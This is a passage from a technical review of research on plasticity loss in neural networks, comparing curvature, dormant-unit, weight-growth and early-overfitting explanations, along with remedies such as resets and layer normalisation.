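Lyle and colleagues suggested that the curvature of the loss mattered more. They took copies of one agent's network from different stages of training and trained each copy to fit new targets. Early copies reached a low loss quickly. Later copies did not get stuck at a high loss, but they improved more slowly and their loss fluctuated more, as often happens where the loss curves sharply.

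They also tested whether any movement away from the initial weights would have the same effect. Starting from identical weights, they trained one network by gradient descent on a changing task and moved another by random steps of the same length. The loss on a test task became more sharply curved in both networks, but the largest curvatures grew much faster in the trained one. The gradients for different examples started to conflict only in the trained network, where a step that reduced the loss on one example increased it on another.

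Lyle and colleagues compared remedies and found that layer normalisation and a classification loss preserved plasticity best, sometimes better than resetting the last layer. Researchers expect both to smooth the loss landscape. Layer normalisation also raised Double DQN's scores across 57 Atari games, though Lyle and colleagues say they cannot firmly attribute this to plasticity. Since layer normalisation also affects dead units and the effective learning rate, its success does not show that curvature is the cause of plasticity loss.

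Lewandowski, Tanaka and colleagues (2023) looked for simple cases in which the earlier explanations fail, then proposed a different curvature explanation in *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity*. They trained networks on 1,280 images of handwritten digits, periodically reshuffled the labels, and varied only the activation function. The options were ReLU, leaky ReLU, tanh, and no activation function, which makes the network linear. Even a linear network can fit this task, because it has 7,840 adjustable connections between pixels and classes and only 1,280 images to fit.

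The ReLU and leaky ReLU networks learned the first few tasks well, then declined until they did worse than the linear network. The tanh and linear networks kept a low error throughout. None of the earlier indicators matched this pattern. The leaky ReLU network's updates grew, but they should have shrunk if shrinking updates caused plasticity loss. Feature rank fell in the tanh network, which had not lost plasticity. Dormant units and weight norm each did not match the errors for at least one activation function.

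Lewandowski and colleagues then changed feature rank directly, using the penalty that Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues had designed to keep it high. In a leaky ReLU network, both the rank and the error rose between the fifth and tenth tasks. This is stronger evidence against low rank as the cause than a mismatched correlation, because raising the rank did not restore the ability to learn.

Their own explanation is that networks lose directions of curvature. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, gives the curvature along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Sharpness is the largest of these curvatures. Lewandowski and colleagues instead count the directions, using the same 99 per cent rule as for feature rank. If four directions all have a curvature of 1, all four count. If the curvatures are 100, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the first makes up 99.7 per cent of the total, so the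 count is 1. Going from the first case to the second makes the loss a hundred times sharper and removes three directions of curvature, so the two curvature explanations can describe the same change.

Computing the full Hessian of a large network is impractical, so the researchers approximated its rank from the gradients for individual examples, in effect counting how many different directions those gradients take. Networks whose gradients have become nearly parallel would therefore also have a low count. On four series of image tasks, the count at the start of each task tended to fall in networks that lost plasticity and to stay fairly constant in those that did not.

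They also designed a penalty, the Wasserstein regulariser, to preserve curvature. L2 Init pulls each weight towards its own initial value. The Wasserstein regulariser instead sorts each layer's weights by value and compares them with the sorted initial weights. If two weights start at 1 and −1 and end at −1 and 1, the L2 Init penalty is 2² + 2² = 8, but the new penalty is zero. Individual weights can therefore move further while the overall distribution stays the same. Both penalties preserved plasticity and directions of curvature, and the new one gave the lowest error on the two harder series. But both penalties act on the weights and change curvature only indirectly, so their success does not show that losing curvature causes plasticity loss. Lewandowski and colleagues also say they do not know why training removes directions of curvature.

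### Several causes that can act alone

A mechanism can cause plasticity loss in some networks and still be a poor general predictor of it, if most networks lose plasticity for other reasons. In *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, Lyle and colleagues argue that plasticity loss has several independent mechanisms, meaning that blocking one may not stop a network from losing plasticity through another.

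This reply also weakens the reasoning behind the 128-agent study, which ruled out any quantity as a cause if its correlation with plasticity loss changed sign. Saturated units stop the weights from growing, so a badly damaged network can end up with smaller weights than a healthier one even if weight growth caused the damage.

Lyle and colleagues relied partly on timing to distinguish weight growth from the shift in units' summed inputs that leaves units dead or linear. A burst of units became dead or linear just after a single reshuffle of the labels, whereas weight growth caused harm gradually over millions of steps.

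They also used remedies that address one mechanism at a time. Networks with layer normalisation still got steadily worse at new tasks as their weights grew, so weight growth can do harm even when the shift in sums is under control. On this account, that is why layer normalisation worked so well with a small L2 penalty in the classification tasks. Networks with leaky ReLU, whose units cannot die completely, also lost plasticity. Layer normalisation does not fully separate the mechanisms, because it re-centres a whole layer for one input at a time, so a single unit can still have a negative sum for every input.

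Lyle and colleagues call this a "Swiss cheese model" because each remedy leaves gaps that others can cover. Researchers can find the best remedy for each mechanism separately, which takes less work than testing every combination. To see whether plasticity loss had further causes, Lyle and colleagues added three other remedies to normalised networks: a penalty on large gradients, InFeR, and the curvature-aware optimiser Shampoo. None consistently beat layer normalisation with an L2 penalty.

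They then tested this combination on 20 tasks in a row, with changes to the images, the labels or the number of classes. Accuracy tended to improve from task to task. The combination also helped on wildlife photographs presented one camera location at a time. In Atari agents, the L2 penalty interfered with learning, but layer normalisation alone brought modest gains. The evidence for combining remedies is therefore much stronger for classification than for reinforcement learning.

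Plasticity loss does not require sudden changes in the data either. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found that language models lost plasticity when trained on data that did not change over time, and that a model with 5 million weights lost it sooner than one with 27 million. The task never changed in this training, so the burst of dead units that follows a change of task cannot explain the loss.

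Joudaki and colleagues show mathematically that gradient descent can become trapped in a restricted set of weights, which may explain why networks do not recover. One trap consists of frozen units, whose saturated activation functions pass back no gradient. The other consists of cloned units, which have the same incoming and outgoing weights. Clones receive the same gradients, so they stay identical after every update and in effect act as one unit. A network with many clones has a low feature rank, but on this account the low rank is a symptom of the trap that causes plasticity loss. They support the theory with simulations in which changes to the network's design helped it escape.

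### Resets beat a flatter loss

If sharp curvature were the main cause of plasticity loss, an optimiser that finds flatter regions of the loss should be among the best remedies. In *PLASTIC*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2023) tested one such optimiser, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which steers the weights towards regions where small changes to them keep the loss low. They added SAM to DrQ agents and compared it with other remedies, including CReLU, an activation function that outputs the positive and negative parts of each sum separately so that the gradient can always pass through one of them. The table gives interquartile means over ten runs on 26 Atari games and 11 simulated control tasks.

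| Added to the agent | Atari 100k | DeepMind Control |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.258 | 213 |
| Layer normalisation | 0.259 | 412 |
| CReLU | 0.256 | 338 |
| SAM | 0.325 | 278 |
| Resets | 0.343 | 514 |
| All four | 0.421 | 565 |

Klein and colleagues report that SAM greatly reduced sharpness in the Atari agents, while agents with resets had much sharper losses and still scored higher. They conclude that sharpness cannot be the only mechanism. The score gap between SAM and resets is uncertain on Atari, where the confidence intervals overlap, but large on the control tasks. Resets clear inflated value estimates and change how an agent explores, so a higher score may not mean they restored more plasticity. The result is also evidence only against sharpness. An agent's loss could be sharp and still have many directions of curvature, in which case Lewandowski and colleagues' explanation would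 not predict plasticity loss.

Lee and colleagues explain the gap by distinguishing adaptation to new inputs from adaptation to new labels. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 in two experiments, each with 100 changes. One added a new portion of the images every 500 updates, and the other reassigned the labels of whole classes, so that all the cats might move from class 3 to class 4. SAM and layer normalisation helped mainly with new images, while CReLU and resets helped mainly with new labels. An agent faces both kinds of change, which would explain why combining all four worked best. This supports the idea that plasticity loss has several mechanisms, but the remedies differ in too many ways to show that smoothness and gradient flow are the right two.

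### Combining gradient noise with curvature

Lewandowski's later work also found exceptions to the curvature explanation. Baveja, Lewandowski and Schmidt (2025), in *A Unified Noise-Curvature View of Loss of Trainability*, compared pairs of networks in which one kept learning and the other did not. For each of six indicators, they found a pair in which the indicator did not distinguish the two networks or ranked them in the wrong order.

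| Indicator | Kept learning better | Lost trainability | What the indicator did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian rank | Wasserstein penalty | L2 penalty | Stayed high in both |
| Mix of positive and negative sums in units | Leaky ReLU, setting 0.3 | Batch normalisation with weight decay | Fell only in the better network |
| Sharpness | Leaky ReLU, setting 0.3 | Leaky ReLU, setting 0.7 | Rose in both |
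| Weight norm | Leaky ReLU, setting 0.3 | Leaky ReLU, setting 0.7 | Grew similarly in both |
| Gradient size | Wasserstein penalty | Batch normalisation with weight decay | Fell in both, faster in the better network |
| Gradient size relative to weights | Linear network | Leaky ReLU | Fell in both |

In the Hessian rank comparison, the network with the L2 penalty fell to about 10 per cent accuracy, which is chance level for ten classes, while the one with the Wasserstein penalty stayed at about 65 per cent.

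Baveja and colleagues propose that trainability depends on whether the optimiser's steps are too large for the current conditions. Two conditions matter. One is noise: each step uses a gradient estimated from a small batch of examples, and the estimate differs from the true gradient, $g$. If $L$ is the largest curvature along the step, $\sigma^2$ the noise from one example and $B$ the batch size, a step of size $\alpha$ can be expected to lower the loss when

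$$\alpha < \frac{2}{L}\cdot\frac{\|g\|^2}{\|g\|^2+\sigma^2/B}$$

Without noise, this is the usual stability limit that the step size times the curvature must be below 2. If $L$ is 10, $\|g\|^2$ is 1, $\sigma^2$ is 64 and the batch has 16 examples, the noise term is 64/16 = 4, and the limit on the step size falls from 0.2 to 0.04. The limit falls further if the gradient weakens and the noise does not.

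The other condition is how erratically the sharpness changes. Baveja and colleagues track its running average and divide the latest value's squared distance from that average by the average. If the average is 10 and the latest value is 14, this volatility is 16/10 = 1.6. If the latest value is 30, it is 400/10 = 40, and the safe step size becomes 25 times smaller. They combine noise and volatility into a single limit for each layer, and in their tests this limit predicted drops in accuracy better than either did alone.

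They also tested a scheduler that lowers a layer's learning rate when its steps exceed the limit and can raise it early in training. Over 40 rounds of training on randomly labeled handwritten digits, a small network with an L2 penalty fell to chance accuracy, while the same network with the scheduler kept improving. The scheduler also helped networks with the Wasserstein penalty, which had declined only mildly without it. Its success with CReLU is less informative about plasticity, because the ordinary CReLU network did badly from the start and its accuracy had little room to fall.

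This evidence is stronger than the evidence for most of the indicators, because the researchers changed the quantity in their theory and learning improved. But they tested it on only one small network and one kind of task. The account of weight growth in normalised networks also describes the opposite problem, in which steps become too small. Both accounts can be true because the right step size depends on the network, but then no single correction would suit every case.

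### How well do the indicators predict later learning?

An indicator can help forecast plasticity loss without causing it. Wang and colleagues (2026) proved that high feature rank can coexist with no learning at all. To illustrate the idea behind their regression example, suppose a network must give answers for 100 inputs. Its features separate 98 of them perfectly, but the other two produce no activity, so its feature rank is 98 out of a possible 100. If the new task requires a change only for the two silent inputs, and the output weights are zero, the gradient is exactly zero and the network never improves. A wide enough network with random weights would almost certainly remove nearly all of the error in one step.

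The example is artificial, but it shows a weakness of any indicator that ignores the new task's labels. Wang and colleagues' alternative, optimisation readiness, uses them:

$$\text{readiness} = \frac{\|g\|^2}{\text{loss}} \times \frac{\|g\|^2}{\|g\|^2 + V}$$

Here $g$ is the gradient on the new task and $V$ is the variance of its estimate from a small batch. A network scores high if its gradient is large relative to its current loss and consistent from batch to batch. To test this score, they saved networks throughout training and measured how often each indicator correctly identified the more trainable of two copies, where guessing would be right half the time.

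On a simple regression task, readiness correctly ranked 98.7 per cent of pairs by their gain from one training step, against 69.8 per cent for feature rank, 73.4 for Hessian rank and 67.1 for the share of active units. With rearranged handwritten digits, the figures were 90.6, 85.8, 82.1 and 34.6 per cent. The share of active units did worse than guessing on the digits because copies with more active units tended to learn less. Readiness has the advantage of measuring the gradient on the same task whose progress it forecasts, but this makes it less of an explanation. A low score indicates that the next steps will achieve little, but not what went wrong earlier.

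Cheng (2026), in *Local Redundancy*, offers a measure that does not need the new task. Its starting point is that a plastic network can reach many different sets of predictions with one small gradient step. Cheng defines local redundancy as the worst-case cost, in information terms, of having to allow for all the predictions within reach. Nobody can compute this directly, so Cheng proved a lower bound for it:

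$$\text{local redundancy} \ge \epsilon\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\big[\|\nabla_\theta L(\theta; x, y)\|^2\big] + O(\epsilon^2)$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the largest step allowed, $x$ is a set of synthetic images of random coloured rectangles and circles, and the labels $y$ are sampled from the network's predicted probabilities. The network never trains on these images. The expected squared gradient in the bound has the same form as the Fisher information that Achille, Rovere and Soatto tracked in their work on blurred images, but Cheng measures it on these synthetic images instead of the training data.

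Cheng trained a network with 5.5 million weights on a long series of two-class ImageNet tasks. He correlated several indicators, measured after each task, with average accuracy over the next ten tasks. He first removed the general downward trend in accuracy, because any steadily changing quantity would correlate with it.

| Indicator | Correlation with later accuracy |
|---|---|
| Local redundancy | 0.089 |
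| Distance from the initial weights | 0.073 |
| Weight norm | 0.046 |
| Share of dormant units | 0.034 |
| Gradient size on the training data | 0.016 |

Local redundancy's correlation is almost twice that of weight norm and more than twice that of dormant units, but all these correlations are tiny. Local redundancy's, at 0.089, accounts for less than 1 per cent of the remaining variation in accuracy. Some of that variation is unpredictable, because some pairs of classes are much harder to tell apart than others. When Cheng compared ranks instead of raw values, the gap between local redundancy and weight norm was smaller, with correlations of 0.088 and 0.071.

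In a second test, Cheng used the indicators to choose which saved copy of a forecasting network to adapt to data from a different electricity transformer. Choosing the copy with the highest local redundancy gave an average error of 0.1937, compared with 0.1952 for the usual method of choosing the copy with the lowest validation loss. Choosing by dormant units or weight norm did slightly worse than the usual method. Cheng says these results do not show causation, which would require a study that changes plasticity directly.

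### Are these accounts better supported than early overfitting?

By measuring these quantities, researchers have shown that each of the popular ones fails as a general explanation of plasticity loss. In December 2025, *AltNet* still described the precise cause as unknown. Narrower claims have held up much better. For these, researchers changed something specific and the ability to learn changed with it. Changing Adam's settings stopped one kind of collapse, and returning a normalised network's weights to their initial size kept it learning. Adding larger constants to the training targets made later learning progressively worse.

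Early overfitting also has experimental support of this kind, but from changes to the data. Blurring, mislabelling or withholding early examples lowered later accuracy in networks that then trained on the same full dataset. Researchers have no agreed way to measure overfitting inside the network, so nobody has been able to run a test of early overfitting like the one with 128 agents. The mechanistic accounts are better supported as explanations of particular failures to reduce the training loss. They have also faced harder tests than early overfitting as general explanations of plasticity loss, but have not passed them.

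## Why did researchers turn to measurable mechanisms?

Since 2022, most research on plasticity loss has concerned quantities such as dead units, weight norm and feature rank, although none of them has proved to be a general explanation. Klein and colleagues call the first findings about early overfitting "compelling", but say that later work "moved away from the hypothesis of early overfitting" towards measurable explanations. They cite no paper for this shift, so the claim has to be checked against publication dates.

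The table lists the main papers in chronological order, with months where the order within a year matters. In one, from 2021, Dohare, Mahmood and Sutton introduced continual backpropagation, which keeps replacing little-used units. Nikishin and colleagues credit that paper with showing that a network becomes less able to reduce even its training error as the number of tasks grows.

| Date | Paper | What it measured | Account it favoured |
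|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Ellis and Lambon Ralph | Error on early and late patterns | Falling plasticity, which protects early patterns |
| 2017 | Achille and colleagues | Test accuracy after blurred images, Fisher information | Both |
| Oct 2019 | Ash and Adams | Test accuracy after a warm start, gradient sizes | Unbalanced gradients |
| June 2020 | Igl and colleagues | Test accuracy, number of feature directions | Early overfitting |
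| Oct 2020 | Kumar and colleagues | Feature rank | Mechanistic |
| 2021 | Berariu and colleagues | Test accuracy after a warm start | Too little gradient noise |
| 2021 | Dohare, Mahmood and Sutton | Error over a long series of tasks | Mechanistic |
| Apr 2022 | Lyle, Rowland and Dabney | Error on random targets | Mechanistic |
| May 2022 | Nikishin and colleagues | Scores after priming and resets | Early overfitting |
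| 2023 | Li and colleagues | Value error on held-out experience | Overfitting |
| 2023 | Sokar and colleagues | Share of dormant units | Mechanistic |
| 2023 | Lyle and colleagues | Error on random targets, four indicators, curvature | Mechanistic |
| 2023 | Nikishin and colleagues | Scores after plasticity injection | None |
| 2024 | Lyle and colleagues | Linearised units, weight norm, targets with a large mean | Mechanistic, with several causes |
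| 2024 | Hussing and colleagues | Value estimates after priming | Mechanistic |
| 2024 | Dohare and colleagues | Accuracy, dead units, weights, feature rank | Mechanistic |
| 2025 | Baveja and colleagues | Gradient noise, changes in sharpness | Mechanistic |
| 2026 | Nguyen and colleagues | Which problems a language model improves on | Primacy bias, in a wide sense |
| 2026 | Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues | Speed of learning Vietnamese, three indicators | None |

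### Did the field move away from early overfitting?

The early overfitting and mechanistic accounts developed side by side, and early overfitting was never a settled view that researchers later gave up. Kumar and colleagues published on feature rank four months after Igl and colleagues proposed legacy features, and two more mechanistic papers came out before anyone had named the primacy bias. Igl and colleagues had also considered dead units as an explanation in 2020 and argued against it.

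In 2022, Nikishin and colleagues treated early overfitting and capacity loss as compatible. They cited work on feature rank and capacity loss as evidence that value networks gradually lose the ability to represent some functions, and conjectured that this "amplifies the effect of first data points". If so, a measurable decline makes early overfitting worse.

The proportions did change, with six of the table's ten papers from 2023 onwards favouring a mechanism and only two blaming overfitting or early experience. The table is a selection, but newer papers give the same impression. In August 2026, Kastner and colleagues highlighted three recently described mechanisms: dormant units, out-of-date averages in optimisers such as Adam, and a falling effective learning rate. Early overfitting is not among them. *Load Balancing Neurons* (November 2026) routinely reports the share of dormant units,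 weight size, feature rank and the largest singular value of any layer's weights.

Researchers still use early overfitting to explain plasticity loss, however. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) says that plasticity loss usually reflects a network that has become too specialised to the early stages of training. Its remedy changes how much weight an agent gives to each stored experience. Klein and colleagues also write elsewhere in their survey that a network which starts on a small part of the data may overfit, and that the damage persists after the rest arrives.

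Between versions of the survey, they also demoted early overfitting from a cause of plasticity loss to a pathology, without a new experiment on early data. The November 2024 version lists "Early Overfitting" as one of nine causes. The revised version puts the same passage under the heading "Primacy Bias", among the pathologies, meaning the states of a network that has lost plasticity. It lists a high replay ratio, which gives an agent the chance to overfit early, as a driver.

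Their history also overstates one connection between papers. They say that the primacy bias paper confirmed in deep reinforcement learning what Igl and colleagues had found on toy datasets. But Igl and colleagues had also tested agents, on game levels the agents had never seen, whereas the primacy bias experiments scored agents in the environments where they trained. The primacy bias paper gave the same explanation but did not repeat the earlier measurement.

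### Rival origin stories

Whether the turn to mechanisms looks like progress depends partly on where the history starts. Achille and colleagues reported lasting harm from blurred images in 2017, and Ash and Adams posted their warm-start results eight months before the paper by Igl and colleagues appeared. Klein and colleagues nevertheless treat the Igl paper as the earliest on harm from early overfitting. Their claim is fairer if it refers to the explanation, since Igl and colleagues were the first of these three groups to propose that a network keeps suboptimal features because they are already available. Igl and colleagues seem to have worked independently of the warm-start study, which neither their paper nor the primacy bias paper cites.

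Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, give nearly the reverse history. They write that plasticity loss was "initially attributed to dormant neurons", but the papers they cite for this date from 2023 and 2024, well after the work on legacy features and feature rank. They also say that early research mostly concerned trainability and present the warm-start result as a later complication, although the warm-start paper is older than every paper they cite for trainability. In deep learning, the order was closer to the opposite, with three studies of test accuracy appearing between 2019 and 2021.

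Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues and Dohare and colleagues, in their preprint, both go back to the psychologists' networks of 2000, but Dohare and colleagues do not regard any of the earlier evidence as a fully satisfactory demonstration. The psychologists' networks were shallow by today's standards and used neither ReLU nor Adam. A later image classification study by Chaudhry and colleagues had only ten tasks and added new output units for each one. Removing the old outputs eliminated most of the loss of plasticity, which suggests that interference from those outputs had caused it. Dohare and colleagues considered the effect in Berariu and colleagues' work small, and reinforcement learning too complicated to allow firm conclusions. Their objections are reasonable, but they lead up to their own series of 2,000 tasks, so this is not a neutral history.

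In 2023, Nikishin and colleagues traced the problem even further back, to a 1989 paper by McCloskey and Cohen on the trade-off between keeping old skills and learning new ones. That paper is the origin of the problem rather than of any particular explanation. The effect can reasonably be dated to 2000 in small networks and 2019 in modern image classifiers, and both legacy features and feature rank to 2020. Of the possible starting points, the dates rule out only dormant units.

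### Reasons that researchers state

Lyle and colleagues explain in the abstract of their 2023 paper that they wanted to understand plasticity loss mechanistically to guide targeted solutions. Measuring which units are dormant shows researchers which ones to repair, whereas a diagnosis of early overfitting doesn't identify which part of the network reflects the first data too closely. The remedy based on that diagnosis replaced whole layers, and the agent temporarily lost its skill.

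Researchers can also use an indicator to adjust a remedy during training. Klein and colleagues describe two agents, DrM and ACE, that partially reset their networks by mixing in fresh random weights. DrM adjusts the strength of the reset based on the share of dormant units, and ACE based on the share of units with very small gradients. Without such an indicator, researchers have to choose the strength in advance.

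Targeted repair has only partly fulfilled its promise, on Klein and colleagues' own evidence. They reviewed about 50 remedies and report that general regularisation methods from supervised learning consistently do better than methods designed specifically to preserve plasticity, so knowing which part of a network looks damaged has been less useful than one might expect.

A second stated reason is measurability. In the first version of their survey, Klein and colleagues contrast changing data, which they call broad and hard to quantify, with the number of dead units, "a specific, measurable property" of a network at a given moment. The contrast also applies to early overfitting, though they were not discussing it there. Some indicators may also help predict plasticity loss. In *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Prakash, He and colleagues found that networks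 fail to learn a new task after the directions of curvature collapse at the start of that task.

Researchers noticed early, however, that a quantity can be easy to measure without being the right one. In 2023, Nikishin and colleagues called saturated units and feature rank "proxy measures" and doubted how well they capture plasticity. Wang and colleagues list three studies, published between 2023 and 2025, in which the common indicators were inconsistent or misleading. *Load Balancing Neurons* gives an example of how one indicator can affect another. A dormant unit receives no gradient, so a penalty on large weights shrinks its weights unopposed. For a given network and penalty, small weights may therefore mean that much of the network is dormant, although researchers usually take them as a good sign.

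Early overfitting could be partly measured, since Li and colleagues had tracked value error on held-out experience, but no measure located it in a specific part of the network.

The third reason is that researchers wanted cleaner experiments. Nikishin and colleagues designed plasticity injection to separate faults in the network from poor exploration, and Dohare and colleagues chose supervised tasks for the same purpose. This made plasticity loss easier to isolate, but it also removed what Nikishin and colleagues had considered most dangerous about the primacy bias in 2022, that an agent with a poor policy collects poor data.

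*Plasticine* (2025) offers an explanation for why plasticity loss became a priority so late. The problem appears only when a neural network replaces the tables in which classical reinforcement learning stored its values, so researchers who worked with tables had no reason to look for it. This may explain the late start, although agents with neural networks had been playing Atari games for years by then. It does not explain why researchers would prefer one account of plasticity loss over the other.

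None of these stated reasons is evidence against early overfitting. They are reasons why mechanisms are more convenient to study.

### Reasons that the papers suggest

Other reasons for the shift have to be inferred, because the researchers do not state them. The most important is probably the choice of benchmark. Ash and Adams, Igl and colleagues, and Berariu and colleagues all finished training on correctly labelled images and measured test accuracy. Many later studies repeatedly shuffled the labels at random, so they could measure only trainability. If early overfitting mainly harms generalisation, such a benchmark cannot detect that harm, and researchers who use one will naturally look for faults in the learning process.

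Klein and colleagues come close to this point in the 2024 version, where they report that existing remedies had concentrated on trainability and neglected generalisation. But the change of benchmark was incomplete. In the long ImageNet series, Dohare and colleagues scored each task on 200 held-out images but still looked for the cause in units and weights.

The new benchmarks also changed the data abruptly, which may have made plasticity loss look worse than it usually is. Liu and Mou tested this by replacing each sudden switch with small steps. For random labels, they gradually blended an image's old label into a uniform distribution over all the classes, then blended that into the new label. With ten classes, the old label has a probability of 0.55 halfway through the first stage, and every other label has 0.05. They blended the pixels of rearranged images in a similar way, and for other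 tasks they mixed examples from the old and new datasets in changing proportions. Gradual change substantially reduced plasticity loss across four image and text benchmarks. Abruptness cannot be the whole cause, since Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found plasticity loss in language models whose training data never changed. But abrupt changes may have helped the mechanistic account by producing dramatic failures to explain.

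Another likely reason is that work on continual learning, where a network faces one task after another, merged with work on reinforcement learning. In 2022, Nikishin and colleagues distinguished the two, arguing that, unlike an agent, a continual learner cannot influence its data stream. In *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Abbas, Zhao and colleagues trained agents on a repeating sequence of Atari games and found that the agents lost the ability to learn good policies. The researchers treat loss of plasticity, rank collapse, capacity loss and the primacy bias as "guises" of one phenomenon.

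This made the primacy bias another description of the problem rather than an explanation for it. Dohare and colleagues suggest that plasticity loss could cause the primacy bias, the reverse of the original explanation. They may be right, but their suggestion rests on a reinterpretation of the 2022 experiments, which could not show which one caused the other.

The merger also brought in cases that early data explain poorly. In the ImageNet series, accuracy sometimes rose over the first few tasks and then declined for hundreds more, so the damage kept growing long after the first data had gone. In reinforcement learning, Klein and colleagues point out that Double DQN loses plasticity on Phoenix and Space Invaders even without a high replay ratio. In Space Invaders, Nikishin and colleagues got the same result whether they injected new weights after 25, 50 or 100 million frames, and they infer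 that the loss may not have mattered until about halfway through training. Early overfitting could still explain these results if poor features do harm only once the game requires better ones, but that would have to be shown. Of the inferred reasons for turning to measurable mechanisms, only this one counts against early overfitting as a general explanation.

Some of the same people were by then working on both lines of research. Evgenii Nikishin, first author of the primacy bias paper, worked on plasticity injection during an internship at DeepMind and co-authored Lyle and colleagues' 2023 paper. Lyle and Dabney, who had studied capacity loss, worked on both projects. These researchers settled on the vocabulary of plasticity.

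### Resets without the overfitting

The vocabulary began to change with the primacy bias group's next paper. D'Oro and colleagues, including all five people who wrote the primacy bias paper, presented it at a workshop in late 2022, according to Nikishin's publication list. They kept the resets, but their poster does not mention overfitting to early data. It cites Berariu and colleagues for the idea that a network loses its ability to learn and generalise as it receives more updates. Klein and colleagues later summarised the difference as a move from blaming early samples to blaming early plasticity loss.

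The original definition of the primacy bias was a tendency to "overfit initial experiences". In 2023, the plasticity injection paper by Nikishin and colleagues instead defined it as a tendency to "excessively train on early data". This wording describes the training procedure and leaves open how that training affects the network. The paper also cites the original reset results, which fit both definitions, as support for the hypothesis that resets mitigate plasticity loss.

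Researchers who gave up the idea of early overfitting had no reason to give up resets, because resets had never depended on a particular explanation. The primacy bias paper notes that Anderson and colleagues had already restarted individual hidden units in a value-learning network in 1993 and found that the network learned faster. Klein and colleagues now list several effects of partial resets, including fewer dead units, smaller weights and gradients that do not vanish, and add that resets may help agents explore.

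## Can the two accounts be reconciled?

Resets help under either account, so early overfitting and measurable damage may be compatible in one of three ways. They could be separate problems that tend to occur under similar conditions. They could be one process, which some researchers describe in terms of the data and others in terms of the weights. Or there could be a trade-off, in which the changes that help a network with its present data make it worse at learning from later data.

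### Separate problems

If the problems are separate, a network should be able to have one without the other. Lee and colleagues come closest to showing this in their 2024 warm-start study. They used four networks, from a three-layer one for handwritten digits to a vision transformer, which processes a picture as a sequence of patches. The first phase had the same number of updates however small the first sample was, so networks given a tenth of the data trained on it for a thousand epochs, sometimes with half the labels random. The networks still went on to classify almost the whole training set correctly, and only their test accuracy suffered.

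Tuning Adam's settings also affected the two failures differently. In the 2023 random-label experiment by Lyle and colleagues, changing these settings was enough to prevent a collapse in trainability. When Lee and colleagues tuned the same settings, a larger constant in Adam's divisor narrowed the gap in test accuracy but did not close it, and changing the speed of the running averages made little difference.

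This evidence shows that a network can generalise badly while still fitting its training data, but a network that cannot fit its training data has learned little that could generalise. Modern networks can also lose trainability. Lee and colleagues changed the data only once, but when Liu and Mou repeatedly redrew the labels of CIFAR-10, an 18-layer network of the same type became harder to train.

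In reinforcement learning, the two failures often occur together. Juliani and Ash (2024), in *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO agents to collect blue jewels and avoid red ones in a small grid world. Training ran in rounds, starting with 100 layouts. Between rounds, they shuffled the pixels, replaced the layouts with 100 new ones, or added 100 new ones. After shuffling or replacement, agents that kept their weights did clearly worse than agents that restarted from random weights every round. When layouts were added, agents that kept their weights had some advantage in training but did worse than restarted agents on unseen layouts. The new layouts came from the same distribution as the old ones, so even starting from weights learned on equivalent data did harm.

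Agents with larger weights and more dead units tended to have lower rewards in both training and testing. When Juliani and Ash put five measurements into one regression, however, weight size and gradient size predicted the training reward, and dead units added no predictive power. Only dead units predicted the test reward. They suspect that weight growth also causes the dead units, though they say their analysis does not establish causes.

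They also argue that plasticity loss cannot be overfitting, because curing it should improve both training and test performance, while overfitting improves training performance at the expense of test performance. This is true of overfitting to the current data, but the early-overfitting account concerns data from previous rounds. An agent whose features fit old layouts too closely could easily do badly on new ones in both training and testing.

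Their results for layer normalisation are better evidence that the problems differ. It fixed the decline in training reward, but its effect on test reward was inconsistent, and after pixel shuffling the normalised agents did worse in testing than untreated ones. Regularising towards the initial weights, or slightly shrinking the weights and adding a little noise at every step, fixed both problems.

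### Critical periods without dead units

Deep linear networks separate the two accounts more clearly. They have several layers but no activation function, so their units cannot die or saturate. *FIRE* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2026) cites three earlier studies for the finding that linear networks do not lose plasticity, and the linear network that Lewandowski and colleagues trained on reshuffled labels also kept learning. If early data can still do lasting harm in such a network, that harm does not depend on inactive units.

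Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, trained a linear network with two parallel pathways, like two eyes, whose outputs were added together. Blocking one pathway for the first 15 epochs permanently left the other with most of the features, while blocking it for 15 epochs from epoch 100 had almost no effect. The early effect was stronger in deeper networks, across depths from 2 to 13 layers.

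The mathematics shows why. Take one feature with a correct strength of $S$, and let each pathway have two layers, with weights $p$ and $q$ for this feature. Pathway $a$ then contributes $K_a = p_a q_a$, and under gradient descent its contribution changes at a rate of

$$\frac{dK_a}{dt} \propto (p_a^2 + q_a^2)\,(S - K_a - K_b)$$

The last factor is the remaining error. Suppose that $S$ is 10 and that pathway $a$ reaches 10 while pathway $b$ is blocked. The error is then zero, so when $b$ reopens, its rate of change is also zero. Pathway $b$ is undamaged, but it does not learn because pathway $a$ already fits the data.

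The network's answers are correct in this experiment, and the only permanent effect is on which pathway produces them. Kleinman and colleagues studied generalisation separately, using networks that fill in the missing entries of a table, as a recommendation system does with film ratings. Training on one table first damaged performance on another when brittle features from the first were enough to explain the known entries of the second. The effect was again stronger in deeper networks. This is very close to the legacy-feature hypothesis, although these networks have no units that can die.

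Early data can therefore do harm without the usual signs of damage. But these models are small and idealised, and weights can still grow in linear networks, so the result does not show that dead units and weight growth are irrelevant in ordinary networks.

### One process at two levels

The remaining error also matters in the theory presented in *DASH* (Shin, Oh and colleagues, 2024), which covers warm starts where the old and new data come from the same source. *DASH* attributes the lost accuracy mainly to memorising noise.

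In their model, each picture contains features that it shares with other pictures of its class, and some noise of its own. The network learns a shared feature only if that feature occurs in enough of the pictures it has not yet fitted. When no remaining feature is common enough, it memorises the noise. Suppose a feature must occur in 50 unfitted pictures to be learned, and it occurs in 40 from each half of the data. A fresh network trained on everything has 80 such pictures and learns the feature. A network warm-started on the first half has already memorised 40 of them, which no longer produce any loss, so only the 40 new ones count and it memorises those as well. It ends up classifying every training picture correctly without learning the feature.

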